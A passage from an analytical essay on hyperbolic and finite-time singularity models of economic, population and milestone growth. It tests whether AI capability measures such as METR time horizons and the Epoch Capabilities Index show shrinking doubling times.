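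Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette handled the irregularities in another way, by making them part of the curve. In the work that Sandberg quotes on changes of regime, they fitted world population, output and stock-market prices to a hyperbola with waves in it. Roughly, the curve is

1/(t∗ − t)^m × [1 + c cos(ω ln(t∗ − t) + φ)]

The cosine repeats whenever the logarithm of the time left falls by 2π/ω, so each wave is shorter than the last by a constant factor, and infinitely many fit in before t∗. They chose this form because similar waves appear in materials about to break and in other physical systems. They put the blow-up date for population and output at 2052, give or take ten years. They expected an irreversible end to the present era, which no ordinary invention could prevent because inventions drive the growth that leads to it.

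The waves let the curve follow slow and fast periods that a plain hyperbola misses. But the constants c, ω and φ also make it easier for the curve to fit noise, and a few dozen rough estimates can provide only weak evidence that the waves are real.

### Cities and the pace of innovation

Luis Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues based their 2007 model of city growth on better data than anyone has for ancient economies. They compared modern cities of different sizes and found that measures of wealth and innovation rise faster than population, in proportion to X^β, where X is the city's population and β is above 1. Infrastructure grows more slowly than population. A large city therefore produces more per person and needs less infrastructure per person. In animals, by contrast, heart rate and the pace of life slow as body size increases.

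The growth equation from the discussion of ceilings follows if a city divides all its output between upkeep and expansion. In that model, a growing city avoids collapse only if innovations keep removing shortages, and the time available for each innovation shrinks in proportion to 1/X^(β − 1).

Suppose that β is 1.15, that the first such innovation has to arrive within 50 years, and that the city doubles in size between innovations. Each interval is then 10% shorter than the last, as in the time-horizon forecast from *AI 2027*. After ten doublings, the city is a thousand times as large and the next innovation has to arrive within 18 years. The intervals add up to about 500 years, so the model reaches a singularity at a finite date, but for a long time the pace of innovation has to rise only moderately.

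Kremer's model and the city model interpret a record of ever more frequent innovations differently. In Kremer's model a larger population produces ideas faster, whereas in the city model a larger city needs them faster, with no guarantee that they will arrive. A history of places that survived would show shrinking gaps between innovations in both cases, because the places where an innovation came too late would have stopped growing. The city model also assumes that a growing city will come to resemble the cities that are already larger, which a comparison at one moment can't establish.

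### Lists of milestones

Other writers look at the gaps between major events instead of a quantity such as population. The astronomer Gerald Hawkins had five "mindsteps", fundamental changes in how people think. Sandberg gives the equation for their dates:

Mₙ = −30,629 + 98,048 × (1/4 + 1/4² + … + 1/4ⁿ)

The equation gives dates of about 6100 BCE, 11 CE, 1543, 1926, 2021, 2045 and 2051, with each gap a quarter of the one before. The series in its brackets approaches one-third, so the dates approach 2053. Because the equation has three adjustable numbers (a start, a scale and a ratio), fitting it to five data points provides very little test of it.

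Theodore Modis collected a longer list of turning points from several sources, from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet. He assumed that the jump in complexity at each event is inversely proportional to the time until the next event. The best-fitting logistic curve implies that the gaps between events should soon start to lengthen. Kurzweil plotted the same list and concluded that the rate of major change doubles every decade. In response, Modis criticised Kurzweil's method and questioned whether the data were independent.

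Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, describe the list with a hyperbola. They do the same for a list of 20 biological and social turning points by the physicist Alexander Panov. Andrey Korotayev, who studies mathematical models of history, had earlier re-analysed these patterns. The rate of events, measured as one divided by the gap between them, is

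- 2.054/(2029 − t) for the Modis–Kurzweil list;
- 1.886/(2027 − t) for Panov's list.

A constant of exactly 2 would make each gap half of the time left, as in the halving series. Both lists come remarkably close.

Analysts have fitted a logistic curve, an exponentially rising rate and a hyperbola to the same Modis–Kurzweil list of events. These correspond to the three positions in the argument about machine progress. The three curves look alike until near the end, where the list has only a few events.

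Sandberg describes two biases that make lists of milestones unreliable. The first is that people know more about recent events and find them more dramatic. The second is that it's easy to choose milestones that fit a pattern, intentionally or not.

The first bias can produce a singularity by itself. Suppose someone in 2000 lists important events from 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 years earlier, because older events have to be twice as important to come to mind. The gaps between events, from oldest to newest, are 80, 40, 20 and 10 years. They halve each time, so the dates converge on 2000, the year the person made the list. Someone with the same habits in 1500 would have found a singularity in 1500. Modis and Panov made their lists in the early 2000s, and the fitted dates fall only about a quarter of a century later.

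This weakens the evidence from the most recent events, which have the most influence on the predicted date of the singularity. It can't explain the whole pattern, because billions of years did pass between the first life and the first animals, and human culture does change faster than species evolve.

The entries also show how much choice goes into a list. Bellina and colleagues' list counts the invention of zero and the fall of Rome as a single milestone. It dates the transistor and the discovery of DNA's structure to 50 years before 2020, or 1970, although both happened around 1950. The dates make more sense if counted back from about 2000. A twenty-year error is most of the time between the newest events and the supposed singularity, though it is negligible for events as old as the Cambrian explosion.

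With 2000 as the reference year, the last entry, on the internet and the human genome, falls in 1995. The hyperbola then implies further milestones around 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, each comparable to the invention of agriculture or the Industrial Revolution. This prediction can't clearly fail, because there is no agreed rule for what counts as a milestone. A supporter could easily name four candidates from computing alone that a critic could easily reject.

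Bellina and colleagues derive the hyperbola from a theory in which new things are combinations of existing ones. M elements have 2^M − 1 possible combinations, and if a fraction of these succeed, the rate of discovery grows exponentially with M, as in Moravec's first model. Like Ord, they emphasise that the infinity disappears when the model advances in discrete steps. They also consider it almost impossible to estimate a reliable date for the singularity from such data. An earlier fit to income per person gave 2005, and they regard its closeness to the 2008 financial crisis as a coincidence.

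Patents are a better count of inventions because an office records each one when it happens. Bellina and colleagues report that US patents grew rapidly until about 1860 and roughly exponentially after that. The number of distinct technology codes that describe them grew only linearly up to 1980. The best-dated record of invention shows no hyperbola in the industrial era. This doesn't rule out accelerating technology, because patents don't all represent the same amount of progress.

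### What past growth implies for machine research

Economic growth has sped up enormously over twelve thousand years, and a hyperbola is a fair summary of that acceleration. It doesn't describe the details well, and Hanson's eras may describe them better. Despite its length, the record covers only 15 or 16 doublings of world output, which rose about 46,000-fold between 10,000 BCE and 2019.

This still counts against the view that steady exponential growth is normal and that any acceleration needs extraordinary evidence. Steady growth of a few per cent a year is itself recent. Someone in 1700 who assumed that growth would continue at its usual rate would have failed to predict the largest economic change in history.

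The fits are much weaker evidence about whether machines will produce another acceleration. In the old loop, more food supported more people, who had more ideas. Alexander argues that AI could restore this loop by turning money into researchers, even if the machines were no more intelligent than people. This is plausible, and it removes the most important limit in the old loop, since a company can copy a program far faster than a family can raise a child. But the argument depends on what AI might be able to do, and if AI can't do the research, the past hyperbola gives no reason to expect the acceleration to resume.

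Even if AI restarts the feedback loop, the historical exponent needn't carry over. Kremer's value of 2 and Roodman's 1.55 describe how people, land and ideas affected each other. For software research, the exponent depends on how much extra researchers help and how quickly ideas get harder to find, and ancient population figures can't be used to estimate either. The 2047 date is even less applicable, because it is where the old curve would have ended if population had kept driving growth.

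Von Foerster's formula is the only hyperbolic forecast whose predicted date has arrived. It predicted population well for about 33 years, half the time between its publication and that date. The population growth rate fell below the curve more than a decade before population itself did. A similar forecast of machine progress can therefore be tested earlier by checking whether doubling times are still shrinking as fast as the curve requires, because the level of progress can stay on the curve for years after the acceleration has ended.

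## Do measures of AI capability show shrinking doubling times?

Records of AI capability go back to 2019, which is long enough to look for shrinking doubling times. The best-known record is METR's time horizon. Forecasters have fitted exponentials, hyperbolas and S-shaped curves to it, often using nearly the same data points.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR collects tasks that a computer can score automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them it pays skilled professionals to do the task, and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. Each AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

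chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the task length and b measures how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half at t = h, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the chance of success is 80%.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI system can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a system has an even chance of completing every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

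In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks and recalculated how fast the 50% horizon doubles:

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two columns cover mostly the same AI systems, although METR re-estimated only 14 of the original 33. The trend since 2023 became steeper because estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Task lengths are also least certain for the longest tasks, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

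METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a modelling mistake had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less. By then the best systems could do most of METR's tasks. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) concluded that the apparent acceleration in those months could be real or a statistical artifact. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

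The newest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 update that uses much longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

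That is fast progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR recalls that in January she expected the longest horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40. A horizon of one 40-hour working week already matches that 80th percentile. But a doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, longer than January's figure of 89. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed, but it gives no sign that the doubling time kept shrinking in 2026.

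### One speed-up or a continuing one

In January's table, the doubling time is shorter for more recent windows. Hyperbolic growth would produce this pattern, but so would a single speed-up, because the windows overlap and the longer ones include both the slower growth before it and the faster growth after it. The table below compares METR's figures with two invented histories in which models appear at even intervals up to January 2026.

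| Window | METR | One change of speed | Every doubling 14% shorter than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 196 days |
| since 2023 | 131 days | 108 days | 111 days |
| since 2024 | 89 days | 89 days | 89 days |

In the history with one change, the horizon doubles every 279 days until the end of 2023 and every 89 days after that. In the other history, the doubling time shrinks throughout, and the horizon becomes infinite in September 2026. Both histories match METR's longest and shortest windows by construction, and the intermediate window doesn't distinguish between them. September 2026 has passed, which rules out this hyperbola but not a slower one that becomes infinite later.

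Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers a better test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data, scored each on how well it predicted the next six months, and repeated this as the data grew. One measure was the logarithm of METR's horizon, which rises in a straight line if the horizon grows exponentially. A pair of straight lines scored best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and one for all other models. The reasoning models' line started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

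Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves favours a single speed-up in 2024, when companies began to release reasoning models, but doesn't settle the matter, because several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. The eight included a very extreme hyperbola, in which the logarithm of the horizon becomes infinite, but not an ordinary hyperbola in the horizon itself.

A single speed-up could also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, links the faster pace to rapid growth in spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. This spending can grow faster than the rest of the computing budget only until it takes up a large share of the total, so the post predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The November figure shows no slowdown yet. In January, a main author of METR's original study wrote that horizons had grown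 about sixfold in nine months (METR 2026), which is a doubling roughly every 3.5 months.

### Dates from fitted hyperbolas

METR compared an exponential with a hyperbola in its first paper on time horizons, in March 2025, and found that the exponential fitted much better. After GPT-5 came out that August, a LessWrong user called Valentin2026 published *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*. It used the curve

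H = A/(t∗ − t)^q

where H is the horizon and t∗ the date at which it becomes infinite. Another user, gjm, found a serious error in the comparison. When gjm fitted both curves by the same procedure, the exponential's total error was 0.107 and that of a hyperbola with q = 2 was 0.141. Valentin2026 accepted the correction and added that the hyperbola had "so far no experimental confirmation".

Even a correctly fitted hyperbola would give an unreliable date for the singularity. Suppose we draw one through three of METR's January time-horizon estimates: 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, and the date depends on where in that range the true value lies.

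| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | Date of the blow-up |
|---|---|
| 729 minutes (top of the interval) | July 2026 |
| 320 minutes (METR's estimate) | December 2027 |
| 256 minutes (20% lower) | June 2029 |
| 170 minutes (bottom of the interval) | never |

METR's March correction lowered the readings for recent models by at most 20%. A cut of that size to this one reading would delay the blow-up by a year and a half. At the bottom of the interval, the doubling time didn't shrink between the two periods.

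S-shaped curves have the same weakness. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026), a position paper from February, fitted a logistic curve to METR's data and found that it had already passed its inflection point, where growth starts to slow and the curve is at half its ceiling. The longest horizon METR had measured by then was about six hours, so the ceiling could not be much above 12 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within days of the paper, and the November figure is more than three times as high.

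METR objects to fitting curves that level off, because small differences in early data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. Hyperbolic fits have the same problem with the estimated date of the singularity.

### The ten per cent rule in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* assumes that each doubling of the 80% horizon takes 10% less time than the last, a rate chosen by judgement instead of fitted to data. Under this rule the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, which is January 2029 counting from the scenario's publication in April 2025.

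As titotal objected, the model treated the 10% reduction in each doubling time as certain, although the date depends heavily on it. The date would be October 2032 if each doubling took 5% less time than the last, and October 2027 if each took 15% less.

The next table compares the 10% rule with steady doubling every 3.6 months, both starting from 15 minutes in April 2025.

| Date | 80% horizon, each doubling 10% shorter | 80% horizon, doubling every 3.6 months |
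|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 9 hours | 10 hours |
| November 2027 | 540 hours | 98 hours |
| November 2028 | about 200 million hours | 990 hours |

The evidence so far slightly favors the steady exponential, and a measurement of the horizon in November 2026 couldn't distinguish it from the 10% rule. A measurement of the doubling time could, because under the 10% rule the next doubling should take only 2.6 months. METR's figure of 3.6 months is only weak evidence against the rule, because it is an average over some period, and the average of a shrinking doubling time is always longer than its latest value.

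### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, sped up in 2024 and has since been roughly steady. The best score rose by about 15 points a year from April 2024 to the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and a later estimate with data up to September 2026 gives 14 points a year since September 2024. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year.

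A steady rise in the index is compatible with exponential growth in the horizon. Indices of this kind use a formula from educational testing:

chance of a correct answer = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer on a given question by the same factor, so θ behaves like a logarithm.

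Under the 10% rule, the next doubling of the horizon takes a tenth of the time left before the blow-up. If each doubling is worth the same number of index points, the index should therefore rise faster as that time shrinks. The time left fell from 45 months in April 2025 to 26 in November 2026, so the index should now be rising 1.7 times as fast as it was then, but the published frontier has not sped up by anything close to that much.

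Doubling times may be shrinking for unpublished models. METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic, including test scores for three models better than any the public has seen. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR found that the company's progress from about October 2025 was roughly twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

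This is the best evidence so far for a second acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, argues that the case depends on the internal models. The public models alone are also consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. However, Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public report, and one company's trend line can also steepen because the company is catching up with its rivals. The range includes the 1.7 that the 10% rule predicts, but also much smaller increases, and a second acceleration needn't lead to a third.

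### The trend depends on the tasks and the success rate

Most of this evidence comes from work that a computer can check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found doubling times of two to six months in science questions, mathematics contests and programming. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems in which models get five attempts and no outside tools. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

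The gap is wider on tasks that require judgement. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports agents' estimated success rates on tasks from the company's own research. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A rough calculation converts these figures into time horizons by treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours and fitting them with the kind of logistic curve METR uses.

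| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The doubling times for the 50% and 80% horizons differ almost fourfold because the odds of success rose 3.6-fold on the longer tasks but only 2.9-fold on the shorter ones. This flattened the curve of success rate against task length, moving its 50% point much further than its 80% point. The 80% figures are only suggestive, because they are extrapolated far below the shortest tasks in the data. They do agree with Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which found that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. On METR's own tasks, however, the 50% and 80% trends are very similar.

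The real tasks probably deserve more weight as evidence of whether AI research is heading for a finite-time singularity, because they are closer to the work that would have to speed up. But seven months of data from one company can't show whether a doubling time is shrinking.

### What an infinite horizon would mean

Under the definition in the *AI 2027* reply to titotal, a system better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. If such a system arrives at a definite date, the horizon must reach infinity by then, but exponential growth never reaches infinity in finite time. Ord agrees that a horizon could become infinite but thinks this would mean much less than it sounds.

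He compares the horizon with the mean time between failures, which engineers use to describe how long a machine runs before something goes wrong. Suppose a system makes mistakes on 8% of its tasks, and the error rate falls by two percentage points a year. The mean number of tasks between mistakes is one divided by the error rate:

| Year | Correct | Tasks per mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 12.5 |
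| 2 | 96% | 25 |
| 3 | 98% | 50 |
| 3.5 | 99% | 100 |
| 4 | 100% | infinite |

The last column doubles after two years, then one year, then six months. These doubling times match the halving series exactly, with a blow-up at year 4, although the system improves by only two percentage points a year until it stops making mistakes.

For such cases, Ord borrows a distinction from physics between singularities that come from the choice of coordinates and those that don't. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained a singularity at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that this singularity disappears in better coordinates, while the one at the centre does not. The mean time between failures also becomes infinite because of the choice of measure, since the percentage of correct answers only reaches 100%.

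An infinite METR horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task METR uses, however long. The system could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples, and another system might do the same work with far less computing power. An infinite horizon also wouldn't shorten design cycles, because the horizon measures the length of the tasks a system can complete, not how fast it works.

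*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a measure that would reach infinity even sooner. Because people also fail more often at longer tasks, it defines the horizon as the task length at which an AI system's success curve crosses the human one. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period, and suggests human-level performance in roughly 2026 to 2027. The horizon becomes infinite once the AI's success rate falls no faster with task length than the human rate does.

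According to a comment under *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the human-relative horizon probably follows a hyperbola, while METR's own horizon probably follows an exponential. Both trends describe the same AI systems on the same tasks. The hyperbola gives the date at which machines would match people's reliability on those tasks. According to the same discussion, a stronger human baseline moves that date from early to late 2026.

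### Which claims survive a change of scale

Chess is the clearest example of how much a growth claim depends on the scale. The computer scientist Ed Felten, writing for Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, plotted the strength of chess programs from the 1980s onwards. Computing power and algorithms had improved exponentially, but the programs' Elo ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years. Felten suggested that designing better machines might be similar. If the rate of improvement were proportional only to the logarithm of intelligence, intelligence would grow roughly as T log T, where T is time, which is barely faster than a straight line.

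But Elo is a logarithmic scale, and Ord notes that one could equally describe the same record as exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

The two scales differ even more under Felten's growth law. If Elo grows as T log T, its growth is nearly linear, but the odds grow roughly as T^T, which eventually overtakes every exponential. Both are still finite at every date.

Ord shows that this agreement holds in general. If a quantity passes every finite level before a date t∗, then so do its logarithm and the logarithm of that. Taking logarithms can turn an exponential into a straight line, but it can't remove or create a blow-up.

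A logarithmic index such as Epoch's can hide a singularity until very late. In the halving series that ends at year 4, speed has doubled only 12 times by nine hours before the end, and 22 times by half a minute before it, so the index score would still be modest. The index's slope would give more warning, because it doubles each time the remaining time halves. A percentage score gives no such warning, since it can't rise above 100% however much the underlying ability grows.
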